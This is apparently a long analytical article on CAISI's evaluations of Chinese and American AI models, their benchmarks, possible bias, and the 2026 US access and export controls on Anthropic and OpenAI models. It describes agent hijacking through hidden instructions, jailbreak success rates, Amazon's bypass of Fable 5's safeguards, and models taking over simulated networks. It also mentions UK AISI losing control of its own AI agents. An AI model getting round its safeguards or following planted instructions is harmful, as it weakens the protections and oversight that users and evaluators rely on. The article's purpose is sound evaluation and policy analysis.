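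Under the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Representative Ro Khanna quoted this instruction in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). CAISI's other tasks include comparing American systems with "adversary" ones and looking for security flaws and foreign influence, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

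So the government chose both the country and one of the faults to look for. That doesn't guarantee the result, since a test for censorship can find almost none, as a later one did in Spanish and Arabic. But the clause doesn't require a matching test of how closely American models follow the US government's positions, and readers who see only the faults of Chinese models may conclude that American models have none.

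CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also has a conflict of interest, because it gains when foreign buyers think American models are better and safer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* places the department at the centre of the effort to promote American AI exports. CAISI's own duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure US "dominance" of international standards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI elsewhere over a related concern, that the department's mission of economic growth could clash with safety.

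Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff, who run the tests, as among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But CAISI has only about $15 million this year, while UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

### The first report on DeepSeek

CAISI published its first big comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The gap between the best American model and the best DeepSeek model was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

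The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. In jailbreaking, an attacker words a request to get round the model's training to refuse. With one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

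For the political test, CAISI used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that V3.1 repeated such narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. "Four times as many" is accurate for Chinese, but readers who see only that figure might not realize that most answers contained no such narratives.

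Lutnick announced the report by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's scientists were more careful. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, pointed out that they had called the results preliminary, admitted "methodological limitations" and said that including a model did not imply it was better than any other. Lutnick's boast is a good reason to check the figures, but he didn't produce them.

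CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the results in December 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The scores are more favorable than that phrase suggests. The two models tied at 40% on one hacking benchmark, but Kimi scored 50.5% on the other, compared with 36.7% for V3.1. Kimi also beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, 93.1% to 91.8%. If CAISI's account is slanted, the slant is in its wording, which readers can check against the scores it published.

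### How nine benchmarks became "about 8 months"

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the American frontier. Newspapers and politicians like such figures, but converting test scores into months takes several steps.

CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an unknown ability, θ, and every task an unknown difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

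p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model has an even chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of successes and failures. Models need not all attempt the same tasks, because the tasks they share allow comparison across the rest, and the fit allows for some models having faced harder tasks than others.

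CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which the odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Finally, CAISI plots the scores against release dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then 8 months old, and the trend lines for US and Chinese models were also roughly 8 months apart.

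The result depends heavily on which benchmarks go in and how much each one counts.

| Benchmark | Access to the questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
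| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came close on two more. It lost by 14 to 17 points on the first three. CAISI weights five subjects equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in this list. If the weights applied to these nine alone, the first three would make up half of the total. The three mathematics tests would together make up a fifth, and they hardly separate the three models, which all score above 90%.

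These weights are defensible, since a security body has good reason to care more about hacking than about school mathematics competitions. But weighting all nine benchmarks equally would have put V4 Pro closer to the frontier with the same scores. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results, which is the right safeguard against this problem. But it did select by results for one chart, which shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported beside benchmarks "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". Many readers will remember that chart, although the 8-month estimate doesn't depend on it.

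### Private questions

The two benchmarks that outsiders can't freely inspect, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, are among the three on which V4 Pro did worst. An innocent explanation is that public questions end up in training data and developers tune their models to well-known tests, so scores on them can overstate real ability. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI made this case in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, arguing that governments need tests no model has seen. The problem is real, though Fenkell's company has an interest in the argument because it builds such tests with CAISI.

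Keeping test questions secret makes the results harder to check, though. A sceptic in Beijing can download V4 Pro and repeat the GPQA test, but has to trust CAISI on the PortBench score. The ARC Prize Foundation owns the ARC questions and could check CAISI's result on them. CAISI built PortBench itself and has promised a fuller description. It could also let an evaluator with different ties run the test under a confidentiality agreement, which would keep the questions out of training data.

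CAISI's published methods give some evidence that it did not weaken the Chinese models with a poor set-up. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA to check for errors. When it later tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, it used a special prompt from the developer on the mathematics questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt, so CAISI could have truthfully reported lower scores by leaving it out.

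### Which American model to compare on cost

In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. In 2026 the result largely reversed, with DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

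The result of a cost comparison like this depends mostly on which American model is chosen. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two models are similar in ability, with GPT-5.4 mini scoring 749 points and V4 Pro 800, and their margins of error overlap. But because CAISI excluded the more expensive models, the comparison probably understates how much a customer would save by switching from a typical American model.

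Price lists don't settle which model is cheaper either, because that depends on how much each one reads and writes. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. If each model reads a million tokens and writes 100,000, DeepSeek costs about $2.09 and GPT-5.4 mini $1.20. If each reads only 10,000 and still writes 100,000, DeepSeek costs about 37 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 46 cents. CAISI measured the whole cost of each task, which is better than comparing price lists, but only for tasks that both models solved.

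The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank with no wish to flatter China, wrote that Chinese models on platforms such as OpenRouter were up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese account of its report. This figure and CAISI's 35% can both be right, because the first is a maximum taken from market prices and the second was an average for the cost of solving tasks, compared with one chosen rival. The 35% would still have been more useful to a government that wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models.

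### Whether outsiders find the same gap

Several outside estimates can be compared with CAISI's. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks models with its own index. *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gave its estimate in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). Caixin Global (2026) summarised Stanford University's annual AI Index.

| Estimate | Period or date | What it compares | Gap |
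|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on V4 Pro | May 2026 | Chinese and American frontiers | About 8 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | One Chinese model and its American equal | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American frontiers | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Chinese and American AI | 6 to 7 months |
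| Stanford, via Caixin Global | April 2026 | Scores of the top two models | 2.7% |

CAISI's 8-month gap is one month above Epoch AI's long-run average and well inside its range. Epoch's 4-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, whichever country they came from, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's. Stanford's 2.7% is a difference in scores, which doesn't convert into months at a fixed rate. When the best models' scores bunch together near the top of a test, a small difference can represent a lot of time.

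Analysts who agree on the scores can still disagree about how many months a Chinese model trails American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, explains that developers release models in jumps, so a Chinese model's ability usually falls between those of two American models. If a Chinese model released in September falls between American models from January and May, its gap is 8 months counted from the January model and 4 counted from the May one, while a line fitted through all the American releases might give 6.

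The gap also changes over time. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, along with estimates that the gap could widen to nine months. Artificial Analysis had just changed the index's methods in a way that put Chinese models slightly further behind, so the change may explain part of their apparent slippage.

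CAISI's figure is close to these, which suggests that CAISI did not invent the Chinese lag. The figure could still be biased by a month or two. The agreement covers only general ability, so Epoch's index is no check on CAISI's claims about hijacking, jailbreaks or propaganda.

### The critics' case

The strongest form of the complaint against CAISI concerns its motives and selectivity more than faked numbers. The closest thing to an official Chinese reply came from Wang Lihong, who accused "some countries" of using misleading tests to discredit foreign rivals but named no country or evaluator. The magazine Wenhua Zongheng put a similar view more fully on Huxiu, in its introduction to the think tank's report. It argued that American hawks list security threats to lobby their government to suppress China. The magazine wasn't writing about CAISI, but a Chinese reader could easily apply its argument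 to a body that tests "adversary" systems for a department that promotes exports.

CAISI's published findings partly answer the suspicion that it is captured, because some of them favor Chinese models and a captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish those. In July 2026 CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it resisted CAISI's own attacks better than other open-weight models did, though less well than closed American models. CAISI had also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper on most tests, seven months after Lutnick said that DeepSeek was trailing far behind.

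The complaint about selection is harder to answer. CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters and Chinese models without any, because people who download a Chinese model usually run it without filters. The comparison is accurate for a company that hosts GLM-5.2 itself. It may be unfair to Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test and where it warned that results might differ.

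CAISI's tests are also more useful because little other information is available. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The results were out by launch for nine of the 31. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the count doesn't show which country's developers are more open.

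### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI's most persuasive test of a Chinese model is the one of Kimi K3 that it ran with the UK's AISI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and a week later the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One half of it used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model is given 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to turn each into a working attack. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading its memory. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached that level on 0 of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models averaged 20.

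Luck doesn't explain a difference that large. If Kimi K3 had even a 7% chance of succeeding on each flaw, it would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty. It did make partial progress, with a total score of 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, and the joint report doesn't explain the change. The set-up seems to affect scores by a couple of percentage points, which is too little to matter here.

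The other half was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. The attack takes 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and setting off an alarm had no penalty, so a real company would be harder to break into.

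The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Huxiu reported that the Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Kimi test took a week and was still incomplete, and CAISI needed about three weeks to finish its fuller report on GLM-5.2. A three-day deadline would probably make the reports less thorough while drawing more political attention to each one.

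### Why the safeguards were off

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, which are on in the public versions. This was the right choice for measuring ability, because a blocked request counts as a failed task, and a model that could write an attack would score the same as one that couldn't. Kimi K3 didn't refuse the work, so leaving the filters on would have understated the American models' ability relative to Kimi K3's.

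The American models ran without their filters in this test, so the same figures can't be used to compare safeguards. The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks, but the figures don't show whether American safeguards would stop a member of the public from getting 20 working attacks out of an American model.

CAISI handled this well in the GLM-5.2 report by testing ability with the American filters off, then safeguards with them on, as customers would encounter them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of the ten tasks that asked it to build an attack step by step. These results are a lower bound on the danger of an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it can remove its training to refuse.

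### What a second evaluator adds

A single "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 4.8 if the evaluator is right 90% of the time when honest and has a 10% chance of being captured. If a second evaluator of the same kind also reports "safe", their combined likelihood ratio depends on whether the same influence could have captured both.

If capture is independent, the probabilities multiply. Both evaluators call a safe model safe with probability 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828, and an unsafe one with probability 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.036. Two "safe" verdicts are therefore about 23 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one.

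Now suppose they are captured 10% of the time, always together. For a safe model the total is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.829, almost the same as before. For an unsafe model it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109, three times as high as before, and the ratio drops to 7.6. Nearly all of the false agreement now comes from cases where both are captured.

| Two "safe" reports | If the model is safe | If it is unsafe | Ratio | Confidence from even odds |
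|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of capture | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 | 99% |
| 10% each, independent | 0.828 | 0.036 | 23 | 96% |
| 10% each, halfway between | 0.829 | 0.073 | 11 | 92% |
| 10%, always together | 0.829 | 0.109 | 7.6 | 88% |

Most of the damage comes early. Moving halfway from independent to joint capture already halves the ratio.

If testers are biased against a model, as they may be when it comes from a rival, two unfavourable reports have a ratio of 23 or 7.6, while two favourable ones have the full 81. CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2 therefore deserves more trust than its criticism.

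But it isn't obvious what an American evaluator under pressure would say about Kimi K3. An export department would want the model to be weak, while people who want tighter controls on China would want it to be dangerous. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes how Americans keep seeing China as about to catch up, although the tests consistently put it months behind. The joint report gives each side only part of what it wants. It found Kimi K3 far weaker than the American models but also the first of the two Chinese models to complete the simulated attack, a mixture that no single motive predicts very well.

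The joint report also counts as one report. The institutes shared tests and probably shared any mistakes in them, so the second signature adds little protection against honest error. It is useful because one partner might refuse to sign something false. If a slanted report requires both partners to be captured, and each is captured independently, the chance of a slanted report is 1% and the ratio for the single report is 8.3, close to the 9 of an evaluator with no chance of being captured. If either partner could slant the report without the other noticing, the chance is 19% and the ratio falls to 3.4, which is worse than for one evaluator working alone.

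Britain and the United States are close allies, so their institutes are not fully independent. They have agreed to share research and testing, and CAISI runs many of its solo tests on Inspect, software that UK AISI built. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025, Transformer reported. The British institute also needs American models to test, and the US government can restrict who gets them.

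However, Britain has less to gain commercially than the United States does from making American models look good, and UK AISI has been willing to find fault with them. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for recent models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It seems reasonable to place UK AISI between the table's two middle rows for slant, closer to independence on commercial questions than on intelligence ones. An evaluator in a country with no stake in the rivalry would add more than another close ally. It would need computers to run the tests but not anyone's permission, because Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days.

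### Departures and missing reports

CAISI lost two heads between April and July 2026, while its methods were improving. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Axios was more cautious, writing in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that he had "reportedly" been pushed out. His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, who runs the office above CAISI, took over as acting director.

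CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that in October the White House was planning to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The move would give people who care about the test results closer control over the people who run the tests, though that wouldn't by itself make the results false.

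The reported block on publishing is more serious. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story and quoted the White House's reply, which referred to a "whole-of-government effort" without confirming or denying the pause. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency were to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

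If there was a pause, it didn't stop the release of reports on two Chinese models. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 report followed six days later. If the restriction survived only for American models, the public would learn about the weaknesses of a rival's models but not of American ones, even if every published figure were correct. There is no proof that this was the policy, but it is the pattern to look for.

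CAISI has also stopped reporting censorship results. It last did so in December 2025, when it found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such results. The reason is unknown, and the June pause can't fully explain it, because the V4 Pro report came out on 1 May.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, went further in an August letter to Lutnick. He accused CAISI of a "refusal to publish" findings on Chinese propaganda and said the administration risked leaving the government unable to assess that propaganda. He offered no evidence that CAISI had run the tests and so had findings to withhold. He also wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another, citing public reporting, that the White House had ousted him. Only the resignation is confirmed.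 Khanna has a political interest in embarrassing the administration, but Budd, who doesn't, raised the same worry about publication.

CAISI may have omitted the test because it ran short of staff, lost interest or came under diplomatic pressure. Whatever the reason, the omission doesn't fit the idea that CAISI exists to smear China, because such a body would have kept the test that could most easily produce damaging headlines. Others can fill part of the gap because the models are free to download, and academic researchers have separately found that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than non-Chinese models do.

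### China's tests of its own models

Chinese state bodies also test AI models, but the tests they have made public are mostly of Chinese models. The best known come from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes CAICT's July 2025 results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It withheld most of the names, so customers couldn't tell which two were rated high risk.

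These results are more believable because they are unflattering to Chinese companies and a Chinese state institute published them. CAICT also reported that harmful answers from one unnamed Chinese model rose by 200% when testers tried to get it to misbehave. This supports CAISI's finding that some Chinese models are easy to jailbreak, and it comes from an institute tied to the Chinese government rather than the US one. However, outsiders can't check whether the two institutes tested the same model.

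*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese authorities had begun to build a state-led benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and invented facts. There seems to be no Chinese counterpart yet to CAISI's reports, with named American models and published methods. One would be useful even if Beijing commissioned it to find fault. Chinese testers could start with gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in CAISI's first comparison, and CAISI could then repeat their tests.

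## When governments decide who may test a model

An outside evaluator can test a closed model only with access, which until 2026 was normally the developer's decision. In June of that year the US government barred foreigners from accessing two new Anthropic models. In September it asked developers to keep their newest models from Britain's testers until American agencies had tested them. There is no evidence that either step changed a test result, but a government that decides who may test a model also influences which results the public sees.

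### Amazon's finding and the June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private evaluators had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

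Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, Fortune (2026) reported. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Amazon shared its report with the administration that night, and other companies called too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

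Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. the next day. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

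Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let a list of organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. But he kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

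### Amazon's interests and the dispute over the finding

Amazon had several interests in the matter. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reported that Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. Amazon's cloud business also offers those models to its customers, which include governments.

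As an investor and supplier, Amazon would normally want Fable 5 to stay on sale, so its report went against its own interest, which makes the report more believable. Amazon's government business makes the report less believable, because it gives Amazon a reason to look vigilant. Neither interest matters much when judging whether the bypass worked, because Anthropic accepted that it did. Anthropic disagreed with the government about how much the bypass would help an attacker.

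Fable 5 found a number of software flaws using Amazon's method and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same work. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution.

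The administration reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, CyberScoop reported. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

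Many outside experts sided with Anthropic, including more than 80 security executives and specialists who signed an open letter. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report in detail. She found the bypass easy but judged that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Anthropic, which had the most to lose, had asked her to do the review, according to Fortune. But she has held two government advisory roles, and a reviewer trying to please Anthropic would probably not have stressed how easy the bypass was.

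Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about this particular finding, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it on publicly available models. Whether the government was right to act also depends on what it was trying to prevent. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards a government could use. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, and by that standard the finding looks minor. The second is whether a dangerous ability is present at all, since a government can't take an ability back once it has spread. By the second standard, GPT-5.5 should have been restricted too, because it could do the same work.

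The government may have had other reasons. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. The administration and Anthropic were also already in conflict. Earlier in the year, the administration had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But hostility can't explain everything, because the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

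### How an export control reaches an evaluator

Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter expressly covered deemed exports, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give the models to a foreign institute, such as UK AISI, or to a private evaluator's staff abroad, such as Irregular's in Tel Aviv. It also needed one to give them to a British or Indian employee of an American evaluator, even if that person worked in California. Anthropic's own foreign staff also lost access, so they could no longer help an evaluator set up a test.

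It isn't clear that the law reaches this far. Evaluators usually send their prompts to a model that stays on American servers, and export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access. Reddie (2026) describes the question as unsettled in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Few companies would risk criminal penalties to settle it, though, and Anthropic complied within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

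An American evaluator could avoid the risk of suddenly losing part of its team by hiring only US citizens. If many evaluators did so, fewer testers would have ties to any other country, and agreement among them would be weaker evidence that their findings are right.

### Whether the order stopped any evaluation

There is no public evidence that the June order halted a particular evaluation. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both models before the launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No evaluator is known to have said that it had to abandon its work, but this is weak reassurance because an evaluator's contract might have forbidden it to say so. Most outsiders also couldn't have started a new test while the models were switched off.

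Anthropic built new safeguards after the order and says that CAISI tested both the old and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI must have tested the new ones between 12 and 30 June, when it had access and foreign evaluators did not. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so its praise for the old safeguards was awkward for the department, which makes it more believable. But the public knows of this praise only from one sentence in Anthropic's blog post.

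UK AISI's findings were no easier to see. During the Lords debate, a member said the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The minister replied that the institute had tested the models, without confirming or denying what it had found.

### Britain loses access and regains it

According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, UK AISI was the only non-American body able to judge the safety of the first Mythos model, and it published a warning about the model's hacking ability within a week. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September, was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not test before release. Complaints of American protectionism soon followed.

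Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had no access either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so Anthropic was probably not punishing UK AISI for something the institute had published.

It is less clear who made the decision. In August, CNBC's sources said that new partners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes needed government approval, but the White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. After the June shutdown, a developer might well treat a voluntary request as an order.

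On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that a senior American official said it had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

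If so, the policy had not always kept the British out, since UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Perhaps American agencies had gone first each time and finished early enough to leave the British some time to test before launch.

The administration dropped the request within weeks, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (summarised in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was testing the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute has called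 any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

OpenAI, at least, has since given the institute good access. On 1 December UK AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, against a simulated company network that was hardened against attack and had no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It is not publicly known whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

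### The security case for testing at home first

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American companies shared the models with partners. This argument is serious because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start, which American agencies could use to repair their own networks. Security researchers follow the same principle when they give a software maker time to fix a flaw before making it public. UK AISI's December results make the danger more concrete, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the hardened network cost only $168.

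Each extra tester is also another place a model can leak from. UK AISI lost control of its own AI agents in July. American officials can inspect a laboratory in Maryland and order it to improve its security, but they can only ask for these things in London. They might also wonder who else in the British government would use the model. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design of UK AISI's simulated network, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Britain would probably hesitate too if the Americans wanted access to British models.

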